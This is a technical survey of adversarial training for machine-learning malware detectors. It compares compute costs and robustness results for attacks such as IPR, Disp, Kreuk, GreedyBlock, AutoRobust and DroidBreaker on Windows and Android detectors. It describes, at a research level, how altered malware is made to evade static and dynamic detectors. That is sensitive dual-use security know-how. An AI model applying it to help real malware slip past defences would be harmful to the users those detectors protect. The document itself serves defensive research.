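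Finally, they ran more than 140 workers in parallel on thirteen servers. Each worker took a program from a queue, loaded the model's latest parameters, ran the attack and sent the result to a central process, which batched the results and updated the model. This cut the time for an epoch from several months to between one and ten days.

The table shows how these savings affect IPR. The computation column is the time per example multiplied by 220,000, and the last column is that result divided by 140, assuming no worker is ever idle.

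| IPR attack | Seconds per example | Computation for one epoch | Elapsed time with 140 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 iterations, small programs, old code | 4,424 | 31 years | 80 days |
| Up to 5 iterations, programs up to 5 MB, old code | 2,116 | 14.8 years | 38 days |
| Up to 5 iterations, programs up to 5 MB, repaired code | 132 | 336 days | 2.4 days |

The table cannot isolate the effect of the cap, because the programs in the second row are also larger. The repairs made the attack 16 times faster without changing what the model learned from, so much of the original 31 years came from inefficient software rather than the difficulty of the problem.

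Running the work in parallel shortens the wait, but training on IPR still takes 336 days of processor time. It also means that each example targets a slightly older model than the min-max formula assumes. With 140 workers busy and four examples to a batch, about 35 batches' worth of examples are in progress at any moment, so the central process has typically updated the model some 35 times by the time a worker returns its program. Lucas and colleagues did not measure whether this lag matters, though the models still became much more robust.

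### What more effort buys

An attack that stops after one iteration is unlikely to find the worst variant, so training on examples that take little compute to generate might not protect a model against an attacker who runs more iterations. Lucas and colleagues tested this by training separate models with each iteration cap and then attacking all of them with up to 200 iterations. The results for Disp are below, with processor time again calculated for 220,000 examples.

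| Iterations per training example | Seconds per example | Processor time for one epoch | Disp success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | – | 90% |
| 1 | 28 | 71 days | 30% |
| 3 | 45 | 115 days | 16% |
| 5 | 63 | 160 days | 13% |
| 10 | 101 | 257 days | 9% |

A single iteration gives most of the protection. Two more iterations nearly halve the number of attacks that still succeed and add 44 days of computation, which seems worthwhile. Going from five to ten iterations adds 97 days and lowers the attack success rate by four percentage points.

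Those last four points are uncertain because the researchers attacked 100 malicious programs, which gives a measured rate of 13% a margin of error of roughly seven points in either direction. They repeated every attack five times, which averages out the randomness in the attack but does not show how the results would differ for other malware. All the models faced the same 100 programs, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable than the margin suggests.

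The timings fit a fixed processor time of about 20 seconds per program plus about 8 seconds for each iteration. Even with a single iteration, the fixed part would take up most of the time. Lowering the cap on iterations therefore soon stops helping, and any much faster method has to avoid handling working programs altogether.

For IPR, one iteration reduced attack success from 26% to 18%, and ten reduced it to 7%. The later iterations contributed more here, probably because IPR has four kinds of change and needs several passes to combine them. More iterations of Disp also gave some extra protection against attacks not used in training.

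The cap limits the compute used on each example, but the average still rises as the model becomes more robust. Early in training, attacks often succeed within a few iterations and stop. The model soon learns to resist these attacks, and nearly every attack then runs to the cap.

Training on fewer batches also saves computation. Averaged over the four iteration caps, 10,000 batches of Disp training reduced attack success from 90% to 21%. The remaining 45,000 batches, more than 80% of the total, reduced it only to 14%. With IPR training, attack success fell from 26% to 15% after 10,000 batches and to 10% after 55,000.

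Stopping after 10,000 batches, though, would leave a model that catches less ordinary malware. The original model's TPR at 0.1% FPR was 96.1%. With Disp training it fell to 89.8% after 10,000 batches, then recovered to 93.7% after 25,000 and 94.8% after 55,000. Most of the processor time in a full epoch thus goes towards restoring detection of unmodified malware. A short run is enough to find out whether training on a given attack works, but probably not to produce a detector worth deploying.

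Training on larger changes also helped little. Models trained only on Disp examples with at most 1% growth were almost as robust to Disp as models also trained on examples with 3% and 5% growth (20% attack success compared with 16%). For the Kreuk attack, adding the larger budgets reduced the model's TPR to 17% and made the attacks more successful than before adversarial training. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the training examples need to resemble the expected attack in approach, and that it matters less whether each one is the most effective version.

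### Processor time for a finished model

The 2023 study reported the time per attack and the elapsed time per epoch, but not the total time to train a model. Lucas, Lin and colleagues estimated the totals in a 2024 paper, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*. They estimated that training one of the 2023 models took 1 million to 40 million CPU-seconds, or 12 to 463 days on one processor, depending on the attack, the iteration cap and the number of batches.

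For the most robust model obtained with each training attack, the estimates were:

| Training attack | Million CPU-seconds | Equivalent in days |
|---|---|---|
| IPR | 29.5 | 341 |
| Disp | 10.1 | 117 |
| Kreuk | 0.5 | 6 |
| IPR, Disp and Kreuk together | 15.0 | 173 |

Kreuk training takes little compute because each attack runs in about five seconds and needs hardly any analysis of the code. The Disp figure is low compared with the 257 days calculated above for ten iterations. It matches 25,000 batches of ten-iteration attacks, so the most robust Disp model had apparently not trained for a whole epoch.

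The three-attack model matters most in practice because it resisted all three attacks reasonably well. Its examples took 66 seconds each to generate on average, so 220,000 would take 14.5 million seconds, close to the 2024 estimate of about 15 million. That is almost six months on one processor but about 30 hours on 140 workers, so a team with a server cluster could retrain the model every week.

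These totals are approximate. They include only the time spent generating attacks, not updating the model, so the true totals are somewhat higher. The servers' processors also ranged from old desktop chips to recent workstation chips, so a CPU-second represents more computation on some servers than on others.

### Why testing a detector is also expensive

Developers have to test a finished model with stronger attacks than they used to train it, because weak attacks make it look more robust than it is. The 2023 study tested each model with seven attacks: IPR, plus Disp and Kreuk with three budgets each. The researchers ran each attack five times on each of 100 malicious programs, or 3,500 runs per model.

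With the full 200 iterations allowed, Lucas and colleagues found in 2024 that IPR took an average of 908 seconds per program and Disp 487 seconds. A rough total for one model is therefore

$$500 \times (908 + 3 \times 487 + 3 \times 5) \approx 1.2\ \text{million seconds.}$$

Their own estimate for the 2023 models averages about 1.5 million seconds, or 17 days, and ranges from 40,000 to 3 million seconds. Robust models are likely to be near the top of that range, because an attack stops as soon as it succeeds but runs to its limit if it keeps failing.

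Testing the three-attack model thus takes about a tenth as much processor time as training it, but this adds up because developers have to compare many models to find a good one. They can save several versions of a model at different points in a single training run, without extra training, but each version needs its own attacks. The 2023 study tested 39 versions at 1.5 million seconds each, or nearly two years of processor time for the tests alone.

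When detectors are quick to train, attacking them to test them can take longer than training them. In 2024, researchers trained 375 detectors with GreedyBlock, a method that does not need working programs, and then spent several months attacking them all. This led them to develop quick measurements that predict which detectors are worth attacking in full.

Computing power still limits such tests. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, includes certifiable models, which come with a mathematical guarantee against certain limited changes. Attacking these models directly would have taken too much computation, so the researchers reused adversarial programs made for other detectors. They acknowledge that this may favour the certifiable models, since the programs were not tailored to those models' weaknesses. This made little difference to the comparison, because the certifiable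 models still did not rank near the top.

### Engineering, sandboxes and unsuitable files

The processor time does not include the work of building the attacks. The original IPR tools could produce only some of the possible variants. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) describes how the Lucas team extended IPR to change the same function repeatedly and handle more kinds of instructions and function calls. They also made its handling of the flags register more conservative. This register stores facts about the processor's last result, such as whether it was zero. Later instructions may depend on those facts, so a change that looks harmless can make the program run the wrong instructions. For Disp, the team made it possible to move any run of consecutive instructions and to vary what fills the gap. A developer who wants to train against another kind of attack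 has to do similar work.

Lucas and colleagues assumed that their changes preserved the programs' behaviour and did not run the training examples to check. The fault that altered some bytes twice shows that this assumption can fail unnoticed. A few broken programs probably do little harm in adversarial training, because the detector reads files without running them. But if many are broken, the model learns to recognise files that no attacker would use.

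Checking every example would add greatly to the computing time. *Tarallo* (2025) describes an attack on dynamic detectors. To check that the modified malware still worked, the researchers ran it and the original five times each in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious files. Each run could last up to 300 seconds, so one sample could take 50 minutes. With that time limit, running each of Lucas and colleagues' 220,000 examples just once could have taken 66 million seconds, or about two years, which is more than four times the estimate for generating the three-attack model's examples.

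Many files are also unsuitable for these attacks. A program had to be a 32-bit Windows file that IDA Pro could disassemble, and MalConv had to classify it correctly with high confidence. The program also could not be packed, meaning compressed or encrypted so that the real code appears only when it runs. In the training data, 69,743 of 111,395 malicious files (63%) and 31,421 of 111,258 benign files (28%) met these conditions. Lucas and colleagues do not break down the exclusions by cause, but packing must account for many of them, since 27% of the test files were packed.

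This training includes no adversarial versions of packed programs. The researchers suggest pairing the detector with a good unpacker, which would add another component that can fail.

Preparing so many programs was a large part of the project. The earlier attack experiments used 200 programs, whereas the 2023 study disassembled 126,009 for training, validation and testing. The number matters because the attack cannot change some of a program's bytes, so they appear in every variant. With only a few source programs, the model could memorise those bytes and appear robust without learning anything that applies to other malware.

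The amount of computation each example requires also limits coverage. The 220,000 examples came from about 101,000 suitable training files, so each file appeared in altered form only about twice during training. Al-Dujaili and colleagues, who worked with feature vectors, could run their solver on every malicious file 150 times.

### Costs measured in 2026

Two studies from 2026 show that generating working programs still takes the most computing time. Li and colleagues measured how long it takes to update their image-based detector once a month. The detector trains on a fixed set of older files and 500 new ones. All times are averages per update.

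| Training | Making adversarial programs (hours) | Training the model (hours) | Total (hours) | Relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1× |
| PGD | – | 0.71–1.08 | 0.71–1.08 | 3.0–4.5× |
| MalGuise on new files only | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 3.2× |
| MalGuise on old and new files | 18.17 | 0.22 | 18.40 | 76.8× |

PGD changes the image directly, and the time this takes is included in the training time. MalGuise has to produce a modified program, convert it to an image and score it with the model, up to 240 times per attack. Attacking the older files alone took 17.66 hours with 30 workers. Those files included about 3,060 malicious programs, so each one took at least ten minutes of worker time on average. The attacks have to be rerun every month because the model changes, even though the older files stay the same.

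The 76.8-fold slowdown is a ratio of elapsed times, so it depends on the number of workers. A single worker would have needed about 545 hours, or 23 days, to make the programs, for a model that otherwise trains in a quarter of an hour. These figures are for retraining on stored examples. If Li and colleagues had attacked the current model at every training step, as Lucas and colleagues did, they would have had to repeat the attacks many times within each update.

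The additional computation needed to train on altered old files as well as new ones improved protection very little. MalGuise succeeded 12.9% of the time against the undefended model, 5.1% after training on altered new files and 3.2% after training on both. The model trained on both also caught less than half as much unmodified malware as the one trained on altered new files alone. A developer with this detector would do better to attack only the 500 new files, which adds about half an hour to the monthly update.

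*Phantomware* used far fewer programs but more kinds of attack. Running eleven attacks on five malware samples from one family took about 655 minutes without any sandbox checks, or about 12 minutes per sample for each attack. Much of this time produced nothing usable, because the study kept only variants that evaded the detector. Ten of the attacks produced no such variant for between 44% and 99% of the samples, depending on the attack. The eleventh, which inserts content between sections of the file, failed on only 3.5%.

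Lucas and colleagues avoided this waste by also training on variants that failed to evade the model, which can still raise its error and so be useful for training. Keeping only successful variants wastes the computation spent on every failed search and leaves fewer examples to train on.

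## Cheaper substitutes for working programs as training examples

Most of the processor time spent on adversarial training goes into keeping altered malware functional. Attackers need malware that works, but a static detector does not run the files it classifies, so its training examples need not work. A developer might therefore get the same protection from examples that are much quicker to make. Researchers have tried making random changes that keep the program working, altering feature vectors, overwriting bytes whether or not the program still works afterwards, and editing the record of what a program did in a sandbox.

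### Random changes

Image-recognition developers often use data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, rotated or brightened copies of each picture. Lucas and colleagues tried the equivalent for programs in 2023, and the random changes gave little protection against Disp and none against IPR. For Kreuk attacks, training on programs with random bytes appended, up to 1% of the file's size, reduced attack success from 84% to 79%, whereas training with bytes tuned to mislead the model reduced it to 30%.

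The Kreuk comparison is the most informative because the two sets of examples differ only in the values of the added bytes. Files in both sets should still run, so an example can be realistic and still improve the model very little. The current model also has to misclassify the example, which seldom happens with random variants.

The random IPR model trained for 25,000 batches instead of 55,000, because its examples took so long to make. The shorter training probably does not explain its lack of robustness, since guided IPR training had most of its effect within 10,000 batches.

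### Examples in feature space

Altering feature vectors could save far more time. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training a detector on examples from fast methods of altering Windows malware protects it against a slow, realistic attack. That attack, AIMED, modifies the program file itself. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most promising candidates, and runs the results in a sandbox to check that they still work. AIMED took 45.3 seconds on average to produce one example. PGD, which changes only the feature vector, took 0.002 seconds, making it 22,650 times faster.

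They also tried MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that works on vectors but can satisfy known constraints. For example, the number of individual API imports a vector lists should not exceed its entry for total imports. No program can match a vector that violates such constraints, though satisfying them does not guarantee that a matching program exists.

The detector was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. It used 24,222 features and a collection of 17,584 files, half of them malicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues altered 1,500 malware samples with each method, retrained the forest once on the results and then attacked it with AIMED.

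| Examples used for retraining | Seconds per example | Examples that satisfy the constraints | AIMED samples detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0.002 | 0% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | not reported | 2% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with constraints | 36 | 100% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 45.3 | 100% | 95.24% |

Only the examples from AIMED made the detector noticeably more robust. PGD's gain of 0.58 percentage points is about six of the roughly 1,069 malicious test files, and both versions of MoEvA2 made the detector slightly less robust. Respecting the constraints barely changed robustness, but it made the examples nearly as slow to produce as working programs.

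Using more examples did not make up for their poor quality either. Dyrmishi and colleagues raised the number of feature-space examples from 1,500 to 6,000, and detection of AIMED samples stayed flat. At the reported speeds, generating 6,000 PGD examples takes 12 seconds and generating 1,500 AIMED examples takes about 19 hours, so a developer who chose PGD would save most of a day but gain no protection. The researchers conclude that unrealistic examples that do not help in small numbers never will, whatever the computing budget. A fourfold increase is not enough to show this, but the conclusion fits what they found when they examined the examples themselves.

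### Direction and distance

All three feature-space methods moved the feature vectors in directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.39 to AIMED's, where 1 would mean the same direction.

For distance, they defined a measure called aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is the straight-line distance, $x$ is the original malware, $\hat{x}$ is its altered version and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest benign file that the detector classifies correctly. If that benign file is 10 units away and an attack moves the malware by 0.2 units, the aggressiveness is 0.02, which was the average for PGD. AIMED's average was 42.26, so it typically moved files about 42 times the distance to the nearest benign one.

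However, AIMED's average may not describe a typical file. The published standard deviations are 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2 with constraints, whose average distance was 0.02. Distances cannot be negative, so a few thousand of them with an average that small cannot vary that much. The two standard deviations were probably swapped, in which case a few extremely altered files account for much of AIMED's average.

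The methods also changed different features. PGD altered almost all of them slightly. MoEvA2 altered only those that describe how often each byte value occurs, apparently because the constraints on these features were the easiest to satisfy. AIMED altered these too, along with many features for imported API calls. Retraining the forest on the other methods' examples therefore gave it little information about the region where AIMED's examples lie.

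Training on unrealistic examples did work in another part of the same study, which tested detectors of traffic from botnets, or networks of hijacked computers. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained neural networks on PGD examples, none of which was feasible, and attacked them with FENCE, which produces only feasible traffic features. The trained networks detected every FENCE example in all three datasets, including one where the undefended network had detected none. PGD and FENCE moved the feature vectors in similar directions, with average similarities between 0.88 and 0.97. In the dataset examined most closely, both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from one network port.

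Direction and distance do not fully explain how well a substitute protects a model. In a third experiment, on offensive tweets, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a language model on misspelled sentences and attacked it with sentences that had some words replaced by synonyms. The two kinds of change had a similarity of 0.92 and almost equal aggressiveness, so by these measures training on misspellings should have protected the model well. But it raised recognition of the attacked sentences only from 11.56% to 19.2%, while training on synonyms raised it to 43.21%. The researchers attribute the gap to coverage, because the misspelled sentences lay close together while the synonym attack reached a wider region.

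The malware and botnet experiments also made their PGD examples differently. The botnet networks trained on new examples made against their own current parameters. PGD needs gradients, which a random forest lacks, so the malware experiment used examples made once, against a separate neural network. Those examples exploited that network's errors, which the forest may not have shared. This could explain some of PGD's failure. It is less likely to explain MoEvA2's, because MoEvA2 needs no gradients and could attack the forest itself.

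### Byte edits that break the program

For raw-byte detectors, a developer can compromise by overwriting some of the bytes in a real program. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues reasoned that because the Disp and Kreuk attacks both insert bytes chosen for their large effect on the score, a model might learn to give such bytes less weight even if its training files no longer ran. Their method, Greedy, selects the most influential bytes, up to 1% of the file, and gives them the most misleading values it can find.

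Greedy training lowered the success rates of the Disp, IPR and Kreuk attacks by 26, 16 and 36 percentage points. It also lowered the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 96% to 86%, a larger drop than training on any single real attack caused at the same budget. With budgets of 3% and 5%, the attacks succeeded more often than before training. The team's 2024 paper reports less favourable results for its most robust Greedy model, with a TPR of 76% and an IPR success rate of 30%, slightly above the original model's 26%.

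The 2024 paper also introduced an improved method, GreedyBlock, which changes between one and five blocks of adjacent bytes. The budget sets the share of the file's bytes it may change, so in a file of 200,000 bytes, a 1% budget divided into four blocks would give 500 bytes per block. GreedyBlock puts the blocks where bytes contribute most to the verdict. It estimates each byte's contribution using integrated gradients, a technique that adds up gradients along a path from an empty file to the real one.

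GreedyBlock then fills the blocks with random values and improves them in up to ten rounds. In each round, it shifts the vector that represents each byte in the direction that raises the loss, then chooses the valid byte whose vector is closest to the result. It stops early if the file's score crosses the detection threshold. The same method can alter benign files to raise their scores instead of lowering them. It needs no disassembler because the edits are allowed to destroy instructions or addresses.

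Lucas and colleagues used blocks of bytes instead of scattered bytes because blocks more closely resemble the Disp and Kreuk attacks, which add misleading bytes in continuous stretches. To protect accuracy on ordinary files, they altered only one file in each batch instead of half of them, tried smaller budgets and trained for up to three epochs. They also added dropout, which sets a randomly chosen fraction of a layer's values to zero during training so that the network cannot rely on only a few of them.

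They trained models with every combination of five budgets, five dropout rates at the input and five in the later layers, and evaluated each after one, two and three epochs, which gave 375 models. The table compares the most robust one with earlier models. Robustness is 1 minus the success rate of the most successful attack. The three figures for Disp and Kreuk are for budgets of 1%, 3% and 5%.

| Training | IPR success (%) | Disp success (%) | Kreuk success (%) | Robustness | TPR at 0.1% FPR (%) | Training time (seconds) |
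|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 26 | 78 / 94 / 99 | 65 / 90 / 95 | 0.01 | 96 | – |
| Greedy | 30 | 55 / 69 / 79 | 49 / 64 / 70 | 0.21 | 76 | 200,000 |
| IPR, Disp and Kreuk together | 13 | 10 / 12 / 21 | 9 / 21 / 33 | 0.67 | 91 | 14,960,000 |
| GreedyBlock | 10 | 5 / 10 / 16 | 8 / 15 / 17 | 0.83 | 96 | 929,000 |

The GreedyBlock model resisted all seven attacks better than the three-attack model, which was trained on working programs. The attacks succeeded on average 12% of the time against GreedyBlock and 17% against the three-attack model. GreedyBlock also caught more ordinary malware and took about a sixteenth of the computing time. Much of its lead in robustness comes from Kreuk attacks with a budget of 5%, which succeeded 33% of the time against the three-attack model. That model had trained on Kreuk examples with a budget of only 1%.

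The selection method also favours GreedyBlock. The researchers picked the best of 375 models based on the same attacks and the same 100 malicious programs that determined its final score. Some of those models will have scored well partly by luck, and picking the highest score tends to select them. Luck had less chance to raise the three-attack model's score, because the 2023 study tested it at only three points during training. Testing both models on new malware would show how much of GreedyBlock's lead remains. The average difference of five percentage points could shrink considerably, but chance is very unlikely to explain why the strongest attack's success rate fell from 99% to 17%.

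Part of GreedyBlock's advantage over the 2023 models may come from its added dropout, which they lacked, instead of the altered files. Dropout alone was not enough, since the models with a budget of zero had low robustness, and high dropout at the input tended to reduce it further. No comparison included a model trained on working adversarial programs with moderate dropout, which would help separate the two effects.

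Lucas and colleagues checked whether training on blocks had left the model vulnerable to much smaller changes. They made 214 alterations to malicious files, each changing one to five of the most influential bytes. One altered file evaded the original model, and none evaded the GreedyBlock model.

### Hours or days?

The 2024 paper's title promises robust detectors "in Hours, not Months". Its fastest models took under 28 hours (100,000 seconds) to train, but the most robust one took almost eleven days (929,000 seconds). Training slows down as a model becomes more robust, because GreedyBlock needs more rounds to evade it. On AvastNet, the best model took 37 days (3.2 million seconds), about half as long as Disp training on the same network. The paper gives this model's robustness as 0.71 in one place and 0.88 in another. The second figure matches the highest listed attack success rate, which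 is 12%.

The training times are also not directly comparable, because the older models' times are the combined processor time of many workers generating attacks, while GreedyBlock's are the elapsed time of a single training process. A team with the 2023 study's 140 workers would still finish sooner with working programs than with GreedyBlock, in about 30 hours. GreedyBlock mainly reduces the hardware needed, to one ordinary server, and it spares the developer from building and repairing tools that rewrite programs.

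### Finding robust models without attacking all of them

When training is faster, testing takes the most computation. Lucas and colleagues developed quick measurements, called robustness proxies, to reduce it. Some describe the model's gradients, such as their size and how much they vary between neighbouring bytes. Others measure how quickly the verdict changes when the most influential bytes are removed. The proxies also include the model's true positive rate, its detection threshold and the success of Kreuk attacks, which are quick to run.

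To use the proxies, a developer runs the full attack on a sample of the models and fits a linear regression that predicts robustness from the quick measurements. The developer then applies the regression to the remaining models and attacks only those with the highest predicted robustness. In one trial, the researchers discarded every model with a TPR below 80%, which left 246. They attacked 49 of these to fit the regression, then attacked the tenth of the rest with the highest predictions. Predicted and measured robustness had a correlation of 0.91. The procedure almost always found the model with a robustness of 0.83, and it required full attacks on 69 models instead of 375. At roughly 1.2 million seconds per test, the 306 tests avoided would have taken about a decade of processor time, or less if many of the skipped models were easy to evade.

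The proxies can also save training time. In another trial, Lucas and colleagues stopped the less promising runs after one or two epochs. This cut training from 375 epochs to 219 and the number of models attacked in full to 50, again without lowering the best robustness achieved.

Proxies are better at rejecting weak models than at ranking strong ones. Among the 12 models that survived to the third epoch in that trial, the correlation between predicted and measured robustness was only 0.06, so a developer still has to attack those models to compare them. The regression was also fitted only to GreedyBlock models, and in the first two trials every set of selected proxies included some measure of Kreuk success. It might therefore greatly overestimate the robustness of a defence that stops Kreuk attacks but no others.

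### Editing behaviour reports

For dynamic detectors, making a realistic example takes even longer, because each altered program has to run before the detector can classify it. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, avoid this by editing the sandbox's behaviour report. Their method, AutoRobust, hardens a model used in a commercial antivirus product. The model reads reports that list, among other things, the files and registry keys a program touched (the registry is Windows' settings database), the commands it executed and the API functions it looked up.

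The researchers first worked out which edits to a program's report match behavior an attacker could give the program. A program can always do extra things, so AutoRobust may add entries of any kind. It may replace most entries, for instance by renaming a file, as long as it changes the name everywhere in the report. It may not replace API functions, since that could break the program, and it may not remove entries.

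A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which edits make malware look benign. At each step it chooses an action, which part of the report to change and what kind of text to insert. It can also target the entries that an explanation tool identifies as most important to the verdict, much as GreedyBlock targets influential bytes. After each round of attacks, the detector trains for one epoch on original and edited reports, and the agent then attacks the updated model. This repeats for 15 rounds. The procedure resembles adversarial training more than one-off retraining, although it generates new examples only once per round.

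The agent makes 50,000 to 200,000 edits in each round. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that the whole process would take about seven years on their equipment if every edit required a new program and a 150-second sandbox run. Editing the reports directly took 45 hours on average.

AutoRobust was tested on 26,200 programs, of which 17,600 were malware from three families. The agent could make up to 1,000 or 2,000 edits per report, a generous limit since the average report had about 1,000 entries. Before adversarial training, the detector that separated malware from benign programs missed 73.8% of attacked samples with the lower limit and 80.2% with the higher. Adversarial training with gradient-based changes only reduced these rates to 72.2% and 71.8%, while AutoRobust reduced them to 0% and 1.6%. With AutoRobust, accuracy on unmodified reports rose from 99.0% to 99.1%.

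These figures come from a new agent trained from scratch against the finished model. This is a much better test than reusing old adversarial reports, because the new agent can search for weaknesses that the previous one missed. The hardened model also relied less on file entries and more on executed commands, judging by the explanations of its verdicts. In a second model that identified malware families, API functions became the most important evidence, which makes sense because they are the only entries the agent could not replace.

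### What AutoRobust guarantees

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove a theorem about robustness. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it evades the detector within a fixed number of steps and 0 if it fails. Its average reward is then simply its evasion rate. The theorem states that a detector is robust with probability $p$ against an attacker with a given set of changes if and only if the best possible agent has an average reward of

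$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = P(\text{evasion}) = 1-p.$$

If the best possible agent evades the detector with 16 of 1,000 samples, for example, the average reward is 0.016 and $p$ is 0.984. The theorem makes no assumption about the kind of model, but it requires the best possible agent, and a trained agent may have missed a better strategy. A trained agent's evasion rate of 1.6% therefore shows only that robustness is at most 98.4%. A defender who wants a guarantee needs a lower bound, and the experiment supports 98.4% as a lower bound only to the extent that the agent came close to the best strategy.

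The guarantee also covers only the listed changes. An attacker who rewrites the source code to avoid a suspicious action would remove an entry from the report, which AutoRobust does not allow. The agent replaces whole words, so it does not explore every spelling of a file name. Every edit must also correspond to a working program. The researchers built a proof of concept in the sandbox's monitoring software and checked by hand that the changes were possible, but only for a handful of runs. They did not generate working malware for the final test, so the near-zero rates apply to edited reports. The sandbox had no internet connection, which may have hidden some of the malware's behaviour.

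AutoRobust's edits are still far closer to real attacks than unrestricted gradient changes are, because they follow a list of actions that programs can take. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage here, because the attacker has to produce a working program, while the defender needs only the report that such a program would generate.

### When an unrealistic example is good enough

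Training on PGD examples did not make the random forest more robust, while training on GreedyBlock's broken programs produced a more robust detector than training on working ones. Similarity to the test attacks explains this difference better than realism does, because both kinds of example are unrealistic. GreedyBlock inserts continuous stretches of misleading bytes into real files, as Disp and Kreuk do, whereas PGD and MoEvA2 moved malware in different directions from AIMED. The botnet result also fits this explanation, because the infeasible examples and the feasible attack changed the same feature most.

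The random Kreuk examples show that resembling a real attack is not enough. They had the right form but almost no effect, because their bytes did not exploit the model's errors. A useful substitute apparently has to make the kind of change an attacker would make, and make it where the current model is weak. GreedyBlock and AutoRobust do both, and both keep generating examples as the model changes. The studies differ in so many other ways, including the type of model and the age of the examples, that this explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would train the same detector on several kinds of broken example, each more similar to one real attack than the last.

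A more recent Android paper, *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026), bears on the first condition. It presents an attack that adds or hides individual components of an app, such as permissions, web addresses and API calls. The paper compares this with an attack that only changes entries in the feature vector, which gives a lower bound on the number of changes needed. Against the Drebin detector, both attacks always succeeded and changed 1.0 feature on average. Against SecSVM, a version hardened against evasion, both changed an average of 6.2. The older method of Pierazzi and colleagues, which copies whole pieces of benign apps, changed an average of 20.7 features against Drebin and 26.6 against SecSVM after Scano and colleagues repaired its code.

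Working apps can therefore reproduce feature-space attacks much more closely than the older results suggested. In a test on a real phone, 46 of 50 DroidBreaker apps behaved the same as the originals. Two of the four failures occurred because a tool could not unpack and rebuild those apps even without any changes, and the other two came from gaps in the monitoring. For detectors with features like Drebin's, a feature vector that nobody has built into an app is not necessarily a poor training example.

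The attack also includes a way to calculate what a change to an app does to its features:

$$x' = x + \Pi(Et)$$

The vector $x$ describes the original app, and $t$ records which changes the attacker makes. The matrix $E$ lists the effect of each change on each feature: 1 if the change adds the feature, −1 if it hides it and 0 if it leaves it unchanged. The function $\Pi$ corrects impossible values, such as those that can arise when two changes add the same feature. Suppose an app has the vector (0,1,0). One change adds the first feature, and another hides the second but adds the third as a side effect. Making both changes gives (1,0,1). A search that ignored the side effect would compute (1,0,0), which these changes cannot produce.

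A developer could use the same calculation to make training examples, searching over feasible changes to an app instead of arbitrary changes to its vector. This would take little more computation than ordinary feature-space training and would include the side effects. It would also include hidden features, which the add-only rule of the 2018 Windows experiments left out. Scano and colleagues did not train a detector this way, so whether it would improve robustness is unknown. The approach also depends on knowing which features each change affects. Matching text strings was enough to identify them for Drebin, but a raw-byte network has no named features to match.

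Scano and colleagues' tests also cast doubt on some examples that earlier studies treated as realistic. Before the repairs, the method of Pierazzi and colleagues produced only 4 apps from 100 attempts against Drebin and none against SecSVM, and none of the 4 passed the behaviour tests. Of 50 altered apps that Li and Li had published with *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, 8 behaved like the originals. Broken apps may do little harm as training examples, since GreedyBlock's broken programs worked well. They matter more in robustness tests, where each one that gets past the detector counts as a successful attack even though it could not have harmed anyone.

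## How robustness carries over to attacks absent from training

Developers can train detectors only against attacks that already exist, but attackers can use new ones. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) described this problem early. Of the defences it compared, only adversarial training made detectors significantly more robust. The training helped against every attack within the study's threat model, but it helped most against the attacks used in training. Later studies have measured how much protection remains as the test attack differs more from the training attack.

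### The same attack with a larger budget

Unseen attacks differ least from those in training when only the budget is larger. Disp training with 1% growth protected MalConv almost as well as training on all three budgets. Lucas and colleagues concluded that attackers cannot easily defeat this training just by raising the budget.

Their results for Kreuk attacks are less reassuring. The most robust model trained on Kreuk examples with a 1% budget reduced attack success from 65% to 19% at that budget, from 90% to 37% at 3%, and from 95% to 50% at 5%. These reductions are similar in size, between 45 and 53 percentage points. But raising the budget from 1% to 5% still increased attack success by about 30 points, as it did against the original model. Lucas and colleagues did not test budgets above 5%.

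For PGD attacks on images of programs, adversarial training can lose most of its protection when attackers can change pixels more than in training. Li and colleagues trained their image-based detector on PGD examples that could change each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels. PGD attacks with the same limit succeeded 3.2% of the time against the best model, but attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels succeeded 75.9% of the time. Training with the larger limit reduced this to 12.1%, but the model then caught 57.5% of unmodified malware, compared with 66.6%.

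The two kinds of budget work differently, which may explain the contrast. PGD can move every pixel at once. In a linear detector with weights $w_i$, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction changes the score by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|,$$

so a budget four times as large does four times the damage. Neural networks are not linear, but they often behave similarly over small distances. A larger Disp budget instead adds more misleading bytes of a kind that the model has already learned to discount.

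### The same changes chosen by a different search

Two attackers with the same changes available can still produce different malware because they search differently. McFadden and colleagues tested this in 2026 on seven Android detectors that use Drebin features. Both attackers copied pieces of code from the same collection of benign apps. One was a white-box version of REPLICANT, which learns a strategy by trial and error. The other was APG, an older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which greedily adds the pieces that lower the detector's score the most.

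They hardened each detector against REPLICANT in 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attacker against the current detector, added all the distinct evasive samples the attacker found to the training data, and retrained the detector. They hardened a separate set of detectors with APG in the same way, then tested both sets against both attackers. The table gives the average attack success rates over the seven detectors.

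| Detectors trained against | REPLICANT success (%) | APG success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| APG | 62.4 | 35.6 |

Training against REPLICANT protected the detectors well against APG, which was not used in their training, and did so better than training against APG itself. Training against APG was much less useful against REPLICANT.

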